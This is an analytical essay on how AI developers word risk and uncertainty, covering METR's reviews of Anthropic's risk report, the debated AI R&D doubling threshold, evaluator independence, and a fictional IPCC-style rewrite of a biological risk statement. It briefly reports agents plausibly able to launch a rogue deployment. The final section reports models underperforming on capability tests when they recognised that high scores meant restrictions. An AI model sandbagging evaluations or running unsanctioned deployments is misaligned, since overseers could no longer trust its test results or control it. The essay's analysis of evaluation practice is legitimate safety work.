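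METR reviewed the misalignment section anyway. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but did neither. Its comments led to minor changes and did not alter the reviewers' conclusions.

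A reviewer who has only the report can check whether the eight claims fit together and whether the cited evidence is relevant, but not whether Anthropic left out an incident or whether a monitor works as well as the company believes. Anthropic itself had missed the internet access for some time, so such a review would probably have missed it too.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR had much better access for its review of the section on automated research, published on 5 November. Anthropic's policy treats a doubled rate of progress as an early warning that AI may soon be improving itself faster than anyone can manage. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the doubling is relative to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.

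In the public version of the August report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. The table shows how the statements changed.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic, public report | "Not yet by a factor of 2" |
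| August | Anthropic, private report | Central estimate just below 2 and more likely too high than too low, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| Early November | Anthropic, share-sale filing | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR, using the private report's figures | One leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97 |
| 10 November | Anthropic, amended filing | The company had met the threshold |

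The public statement was consistent with a central estimate below 2. But someone who read only "not yet by a factor of 2" could have imagined a factor of 1.2 as easily as 1.97, and would not have known that the company thought the factor might already be above 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That wording would also have revealed no technical secrets, because it contains no information about how Anthropic trains its models.

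The problem is that the policy applies a sharp boundary to an uncertain measurement. If the estimate is 1.97 and errors in either direction are equally likely, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is only slightly below one half. Anthropic believed its estimate was more likely to be too high, which lowers that chance, but not enough to make "not yet" a fair summary. The policy treats 1.97 and 2.03 differently, although most measurements with a margin of error could not distinguish them.

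METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because a company that crosses an early warning threshold may still be far from a catastrophe. Crossing it is a reason to prepare, and a late warning leaves less time to do so.

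"Plausible" is no more precise than "low". METR had used a similar word in May, in its assessment of AI agents inside four companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) considered the danger of a rogue deployment, meaning agents running without the company's permission. The core finding, as given in URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), was that agents "plausibly" had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal rogue deployment, but not to make it highly robust. Someone who put the chance at 10% and someone who put it at 60% could both have accepted that finding. METR had criticised Anthropic's staff survey for offering no answer more precise than "below 50%", but "plausibly" sets no upper limit.

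### METR's estimate for October

On the same day, METR published a second document, about how fast Anthropic was improving its models by October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

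Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR added that it would not be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3. This is more informative than "about twice" alone, because readers learn that the factor might be well below or well above the threshold.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI, which combines many test results. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers uncertainty about each model's score but not about the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the tasks are. When METR varied its methods, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally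 well. Participants at the IPCC's Maynooth meeting had found the same kind of structural uncertainty in satellite records.

METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic may have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a recent system card had given a factor of about 1.7 and that data on newer internal models, which outsiders could not see, raised it to 1.9. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) With public models alone, one could still argue that a single unusually large advance had interrupted a steady trend.

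The doubling counts only if it is plausibly due to AI. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the cause. It thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%. It called this a subjective and substantially uncertain judgement. Anthropic's staff disagreed on the share.

Doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimated how much more:

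1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. If computing power grows at its old rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the total, perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast.
2. Finding better methods takes both people's work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of that speed-up. People must therefore work 4 times as fast to double the rate, or 9 times as fast to triple it.
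3. The easiest discoveries come first, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more work. Cotra's final guess was a speed-up of about 10.

Anthropic staff had said in informal emoji polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra thought the match surprisingly good. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. The calculation also depends on the assumption that work and computing power matter equally. Still, the calculation shows why Anthropic had to specify in April that its threshold meant overall progress.

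### The threshold, observed or expected

Cotra concluded from METR's report and the policy's text that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Four days later, on 10 November, Anthropic said in its amended filing that it had met the threshold. The company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

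The basis makes the statement compatible with "not yet" in August. Since July the policy has counted a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects, so a company that measures 1.9 today can cross the threshold by forecasting 2.2. But "not yet by a factor of 2" described only the current speed, and the rule in August already covered the expected speed as well. A company that estimated its factor at just under 2, and whose models were still improving, had a strong reason to ask whether it expected to pass 2 soon.

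METR's review may have led Anthropic to make the admission sooner, but the dates don't prove it. In the same week that METR published, Anthropic told investors it might imminently meet the threshold, and it had been reading METR's work before the public could. Anthropic also had a legal reason to choose its words carefully, because a company preparing to sell shares can face claims if its filing misleads investors. That penalty is more immediate than any in its own safety policy.

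### Evidence that only METR could see

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about acceleration. The company's stated reason, given in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published its highest-level conclusions freely, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

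Publishing a method that really does double the speed of AI research would help other developers go faster, including less careful ones, which is a serious reason to redact it. But the redactions also prevent outsiders from checking the reasoning. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have interpreted the same data differently. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

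In May, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's "very low" rating for automated research because of evidence from outside the report, such as months of uneventful public use, and readers could examine most of that evidence themselves. By November, METR had seen far better evidence, but the weak point was now that this evidence was internal to Anthropic and readers could see much less of it.

The approach to risk assessment that METR had set out in mid-October allows it to tell readers whether a company has redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Without this right, Anthropic could have removed most of the evidence and left readers to assume they had seen all of it.

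### Who sets the terms

Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of the pilot report in 2025, and METR (2026) again worked from an unredacted report in March 2026. In both reviews, METR could see what Anthropic had redacted but had little of the raw data behind the report. The table compares three later reviews with the 2010 review of the IPCC.

| | InterAcademy Council, 2010 | METR, May 2026 | METR, 20 October 2026 | METR, 5 November 2026 |
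|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewers | The council chose the committee, after the IPCC and the UN asked for a review | Anthropic engaged METR | Anthropic engaged METR | Anthropic engaged METR |
| What they examined | Procedures, interviews, answers to an open questionnaire | The report and some private material | The internal report only | The private report, internal data and interviews |
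| Redaction of the review | The council published its own report | None | Anthropic had the right and did not use it | Anthropic removed most of the key evidence on acceleration |
| Veto over publication | The council released the report itself | Anthropic had one and did not use it | Anthropic had one and did not use it | None |
| Response | Governments voted on the recommendations and asked for a written answer to each | METR expected two corrections | Comments before publication | A co-founder replied on social media |

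Over these months METR gained access and no longer faced the threat of a veto, but its work was heavily redacted for the first time. The access and the redactions are connected, because a reviewer who sees training data could reveal far more than one who sees only a report. The company therefore has more reason to control what the reviewer publishes.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, made the wider access a standing arrangement. Anthropic said it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access", and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team had six members and that the company could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself.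 But the gap between what evaluators and readers understand may grow if evaluators learn more than they are allowed to publish.

The reviews also differed in how they were funded. One of the IPCC's parent bodies paid for much of the 2010 review. METR took no payment for its acceleration assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. Anthropic also engaged Accenture, a consulting firm, as an evaluator under a paid contract. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, observes that Anthropic announced the contract while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Under Anthropic's October criteria, evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially. Accenture may be large enough to do without one client, but its employees whose jobs depend on the contract may feel less secure.

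Refusing payment does not settle the question of independence either. In September, Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR had too few staff, that it was too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could take away whatever authority METR had. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

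The October terms addressed only part of this. Anthropic gave up its veto, but it still decides which data requests to grant and could end the arrangement. In METR's favour, it told readers in May that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and in November that a threshold had plausibly been crossed without an announcement. Social ties are also hard to avoid in a small field. Even the 2010 committee included a former IPCC author, Syukuro Manabe, but it had eleven other members, and outside experts reviewed its draft.

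The largest difference, shown in the last row of the table, is whether anyone could require a response. In 2010, the IPCC's member governments could demand a written answer to each recommendation, and outsiders could then compare the answers with the new guidance. Anthropic has no members who can make such a demand, so it was free to adopt, reject or leave unanswered METR's advice that "roughly two" would have been a better description than "less than two".

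Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Cotra (2026) thought the discussion of auditors was premature for a more basic reason, writing in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. METR could test "not yet by a factor of 2" because it contains a number, but had no such test for "low".

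## Applying the climate rules to an AI risk statement

An AI developer might publish this sentence: "The risk that our models contribute to a biological catastrophe is very low." Under the 2010 rules, an IPCC author would have to rate the evidence behind the sentence and record the reasoning before publishing it. The rewritten version below follows those rules. The developer, its evidence and its figures are fictional, so the example illustrates the method and does not estimate a real risk.

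### Rewriting "very low"

The first step is to define the harm, the models and the period. "Biological catastrophe" becomes a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. "Contribute to" becomes help without which the attack would have failed or killed 1,000 people or fewer. Otherwise, a model that only corrected an attacker's spelling would count. The claim covers the company's two current models, with their current safeguards, and any help they give during 2027, even if the attack comes later. If it covered only attacks during 2027, the company could report a low risk simply because attacks take longer than a year to prepare.

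Next come evidence and agreement. The company has four kinds of evidence:

- The models score near the top on tests of biological knowledge, so these tests no longer offer any reassurance.
- In a laboratory trial, 40 novices with a model's help did slightly better than 40 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.
- Outside testers attacked the safeguards for three weeks and got past them in a minority of attempts.
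- A year of public use has led to no known attack.

The evidence is varied, but the trial was small and one quiet year reveals little about a rare event. The authors call it "medium".

To rate agreement, the authors ask seven outside specialists to write down a probability for 2027 before discussing it. Five answer between 0.01% and 0.1%, and two answer about 0.5%. The authors call this "medium" agreement and settle on medium confidence.

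On a strict reading of Mastrandrea and colleagues' rules, medium confidence is too low for the developer to add a probability. But IPCC authors have sometimes given one at that level, and this developer has a better reason to. It is going to offer the models anyway, which makes sense only if it thinks the probability is small enough, so readers should be able to see its estimate.

To estimate a range, the authors divide the route to harm into steps. Each estimate assumes that the steps above it have happened.

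| Step | Low estimate | High estimate | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable group tries to use the models for an attack | 5% | 10% | Past attempts, specialists' judgement |
| The group gets past the safeguards unnoticed | 10% | 20% | Outside testers' results |
| The models' help makes the difference between a failed or smaller attack and one that kills more than 1,000 people | 2% | 5% | Laboratory trial, specialists' judgement |
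| All of these happen | 0.01% | 0.1% | Multiplication |

The steps are not independent, because a group skilled enough to defeat the safeguards is probably also better in the laboratory than the novices in the trial. If such a group had a 20% chance of using the help to carry out a mass killing, instead of 5%, the high estimate would be 0.4%. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) criticises published estimates of AI risk for tending to overlook such connections.

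Finally, the authors record their reasoning by publishing the table, naming the people behind each estimate, listing the evidence they have withheld and identifying the outsiders who saw it. They also explain what would change the result. If someone found a reliable way past the safeguards, the 20% would become nearly 100% and the high estimate would rise to 0.5%. The two specialists who gave 0.5% had assumed that someone would find one, so the authors can report the reason for the disagreement as well as its size.

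The statement before:

> The risk that our models contribute to a biological catastrophe is very low.

The statement after:

> We estimate a probability of 0.01–0.1% (between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000) that help from our two current models during 2027 will lead to a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people and would otherwise have failed or killed fewer. We have medium confidence in this range (medium evidence, medium agreement). Two of seven outside specialists estimated about 0.5%, because they expect someone to find a reliable way past our safeguards. The estimate does not apply to later models.

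The new version may still be wrong, but a critic can now identify the faulty estimate. The company can also report different kinds of change separately. It can keep the range and lower the confidence if its laboratory trial turns out to be flawed, or raise the range if its safeguards get worse. When Anthropic changed its risk rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, it used one word for both the risk and its doubts about the evidence.

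### Why the range matters

The difference between a 1% and a 0.01% yearly risk is large when several companies each take that risk. If five developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 4.9% (1 − 0.99⁵). At 0.01% each, it is about 0.05%.

| Yearly risk from each developer | IPCC term for that risk | Five developers, one year | Five developers, ten years |
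|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Exceptionally unlikely | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| 0.1% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 0.01% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0.05% | 0.5% |

The IPCC's lowest likelihood class, "exceptionally unlikely", covers 0 to 1%, so all five developers could truthfully use that term in every row. In the top row, each developer could say every year for a decade that it was "exceptionally unlikely" to cause a catastrophe that year, even though a catastrophe from at least one of the five over the decade was "about as likely as not".

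The developers' risks may not be independent. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that separately developed models may share weaknesses. If a single flaw made all five fail together or not at all, the combined risk would be 1% instead of 4.9%, though the damage might be greater. If no two could fail in the same year, it would be 5%. The combined risk therefore varies by at most a factor of five depending on how the developers' risks are connected, but by a factor of about a hundred depending on whether each developer's risk is 1% or 0.01%.

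Nuclear regulators use much finer scales. Behrens and Özcan report in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American operators must show a risk of damage to the reactor core below 1 in 10,000 per reactor each year. For a large release of radioactivity, the limit is 1 in a million. France sets its limit for reactor failure at 1 in 100,000. An IPCC author would describe all of these as "exceptionally unlikely", but a country with 100 reactors could expect core damage about once a century if they all ran at the American limit, and about once in a thousand years at the French one.

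The American limits are also stricter for worse harms, and an AI scale could work the same way. A company might accept a 0.1% chance of an incident that kills 50 people but not of one that kills a million.

### Proposals for standard terms

Some AI safety researchers have suggested adopting the IPCC's likelihood terms, which are familiar from climate reports and have survived decades of political argument. The terms would work better for AI forecasts with less extreme probabilities, such as whether a model will pass a particular test by next year, than for forecasts of catastrophe. AI researchers often need to discuss probabilities far below 1%, and the terms don't distinguish between probabilities that low. Authors could use numbers for these cases instead, but they are the cases that matter most in reports about catastrophes.

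*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) takes its method from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors trace the ways a system could cause harm, put the likelihood and severity of each into bands that each cover roughly a factor of ten, and write down their assumptions. A workbook then combines the results into a report card. The range of 0.01–0.1% in the rewritten statement is about as wide as one of these bands.

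*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of experts that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative called to prepare a common standard. Under the proposed approach, developers would sort systems into tiers by expected harm and decide in advance which safeguards each tier requires. As an illustration, the paper suggests that a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. If those were yearly figures, five developers that each stayed at 1% would together create a 4.9% chance of serious harm. The paper makes the general point that society accepts the risk from all companies collectively. A standard that assigns each system to a tier would therefore also need a limit on the total risk.

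Touzet and colleagues point to the UK's National Risk Register as a compromise between words and numbers. It places threats as different as pandemics and cyber attacks on one grid, with likelihood categories on one axis and impact categories on the other. Readers can compare the threats without an exact figure for each.

### How the International AI Safety Report words its uncertainty

The *International AI Safety Report* is one of the closest counterparts to an IPCC assessment. Governments commissioned it after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and organisations, contributed to the 2026 edition. Its writers have full discretion over the text, whereas governments must approve an IPCC summary line by line.

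The AI risk statement mostly expresses uncertainty in ordinary words, without numbers. It says that the largest training runs have "likely" passed a certain amount of computing power, and that general-purpose AI will "likely" automate a wide range of cognitive tasks. The first is a guess about something a few companies already know, and the second is a forecast about whole economies. Readers cannot tell whether the writers are equally sure of both.

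"Plausible" covers an even wider range of outcomes. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress until 2030 will slow or stop, continue at its recent pace, or speed up dramatically. They present four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and compare each to an earlier technology. In the slowest, AI stalls as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960, while in the fastest it accelerates as DNA sequencing did after 2000. None of the four comes with a probability, so a government can use them to identify what to prepare for but not to decide how much to spend preparing for each.

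Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Some find such scenarios implausible, while others find them likely enough to deserve attention because the harm could be so great. This is an honest account of the disagreement, but it does not indicate how probable either group thinks these scenarios are. The IPCC's phrase "limited evidence, low agreement" would have suited this topic, and a range of experts' probability estimates would have been more useful.

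The report does include some numbers. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters, who are skilled generalists, gave 8%. Both figures count as "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, so using only that word would have hidden the disagreement.

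Readers can also check a numerical forecast against later results in a way that they can't check the word "plausible". Experts in another study gave a 50% chance that models would reach 75% on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, by 2030. In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body that Bengio co-chairs, put the top FrontierMath score at 88%. One result can't show that the forecasters were badly calibrated, but it is a reason to ask whether they underestimated the pace of progress.

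### The dispute over numerical estimates

Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, argue that decision-makers cannot weigh risks against costs and benefits without estimates of likelihood and harm. They credit this kind of analysis with part of the safety gains in nuclear power and aviation. They object to using test scores instead, because risk depends not only on a model's ability but also on how many people would misuse it, their targets and the safeguards.

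The argument against numbers is that they can make guesses look like measurements. Anthropic made a version of this argument in its 2025 pilot report on sabotage. Bengio and colleagues note that computer scientists cannot yet give "robust, quantifiable assurances" that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

AI systems also lack much of what makes a nuclear estimate possible. An engineer can use the failure rates of a power grid's generators, transformers and breakers to calculate how often the grid will fail. Wisakanto and colleagues favour numbers, but they acknowledge that a modern AI model does not divide into parts with known failure rates. They compare assessing such a model to assessing a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running.

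Wide bands address the complaint about precision, but a wide band can still be in the wrong place. If the true risk in the fictional example were 2%, the range of 0.01–0.1% would be too low by a factor of at least 20. The range would also cover only the routes to harm that its authors had thought of. If a regulator set a limit of 0.1%, a company would have a strong motive to produce an estimate just below it, such as 0.09%.

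Caputo and colleagues want numerical estimates where the evidence allows them, and suggest starting with cybersecurity. Organisations already report many cyber attacks, and AI will probably cause small incidents before large ones, so analysts would have data to work from. For risks whose estimates would have "unacceptably large error bars", they recommend detailed scenarios. Where scenarios are impossible too, they recommend using levels of capability. They consider loss of control one of the harder risks to estimate because its possible outcomes vary so much in severity.

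This seems right, but it should apply to words as well. A company that calls a risk "very low" has ruled out a probability of 30%, so it has made an estimate, even if it has not written one down. If the evidence is too poor to support a range as wide as "below 1%", it is also too poor to support "very low", and the company should instead report "limited evidence, low agreement" and leave the size of the risk open. Companies may prefer "very low" partly because it is more reassuring.

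### Seven rules from the climate record

The IPCC's experience suggests seven rules for a standard that AI developers could share.

1. Keep probability and confidence separate. In 2007 Working Group II rated almost the same conclusion "likely" in one place and "high confidence" in another, and readers could not tell whether the difference meant anything.
2. Print the range beside the word. When the InterAcademy Council asked for this in 2010, the IPCC promised to display its definitions more often instead, although experiments show that few readers look them up. A developer should put the numbers in the sentence itself, including in summaries and press releases.
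3. Do not rate vague claims. Working Group II had "very high confidence" that nearly all of Europe would suffer "some future impacts" of climate change. A claim about AI should name the harm, the models and the period before it receives any rating.
4. Keep old and new scales comparable. The IPCC removed the numbers from its confidence scale in 2010, so nobody can tell whether "high confidence" meant more in 2013 than in 2007. A developer that changes a definition should publish its latest assessment under both versions.
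5. Name someone to enforce the rules. The Review Editors for the 2007 chapter on Asia let it through although its authors had not properly answered comments on the 2035 glacier date. In a company, this person should be able to hold back a report and should not work for the team that wants to release the model.
6. Answer each recommendation publicly. Governments at Busan required this of the IPCC in 2010, and outsiders could then see which recommendations it had weakened.
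7. Schedule the next revision. The IPCC has used the same guidance note since 2010, and in March 2026 its members postponed a wider review of its procedures that was already due.

The fourth and seventh rules are in tension, since every revision makes comparison harder. AI developers have mostly had the opposite problem to the IPCC's, revising their frameworks so often that their terms are hard to compare. A fixed review date would force a company to reconsider a scale that no longer works and stop it from changing the scale just before an awkward result. The company could still update its tests and safeguards at any time, because those changes would not alter the meaning of "0.01–0.1%".

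### Where the comparison fails

Unlike IPCC authors, AI developers assess products they hope to sell. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI observes that the companies under evaluation largely design the safety tests, and that government experts mainly receive the data developers choose to share. Behrens and Özcan describe a different arrangement in the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries, where a government agency decides how much risk is acceptable and the company must prove that it meets the standard. Defined terms make a biased estimate easier to detect but do not remove the developer's motive to produce one. An outside reviewer should therefore estimate the range before seeing the company's figure, for the same reason that IPCC authors should write down their views before a discussion.

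Secrecy is a harder problem. A reader who doubts an IPCC finding can check the published studies the chapter cites, but AI developers often withhold their evidence, sometimes for good reasons. In the fictional example, a full account of how testers defeated the safeguards would help an attacker do the same. The company can publish the 10–20% estimate and let a reviewer examine the details, but everyone else must then trust the reviewer, as readers of METR's redacted assessment had to in November 2026.

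AI models also change much faster than the climate. The IPCC has been estimating climate sensitivity since 1990, and each report could improve on the last because the quantity stayed the same. A risk estimate for an AI model may be out of date within months. The UN panel wrote its first report in about a month and a half, using data up to May 2026. At the launch on 1 July, a speaker said May "already feels like a while ago", according to a United Nations transcript. The panel's next annual report should be ready for a meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. By then, developers will probably have replaced many of the models covered in the first report.

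Rapid change and the rarity of the harm both make it harder to learn whether the estimates were accurate. Suppose five developers each claim a yearly risk of 0.01%, but the true risk for each is 1%. They would still have about a 60% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and they could cite those years as proof that they had been right. Pielke's method of counting failed findings cannot test claims about events this rare. But developers could build a record by also forecasting more common events, such as whether outside testers will defeat a new safeguard within three months.

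The last difference, which has no parallel in climate science, is that an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. These experiments took place in laboratory settings, and the models may not behave that way in ordinary use. Still, the results weaken the usual assumption that more tests give better evidence.

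Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that a safe model would pass a safety test 95% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 1%. If a dangerous model can recognise the test and passes 90% of the time, the chance falls only to about 9.5%. Repeating the test would add little, because the model could recognise it again. An author who counted 20 such passes as "robust evidence" would make the same mistake as one who counted 20 temperature histories based on the same tree rings.
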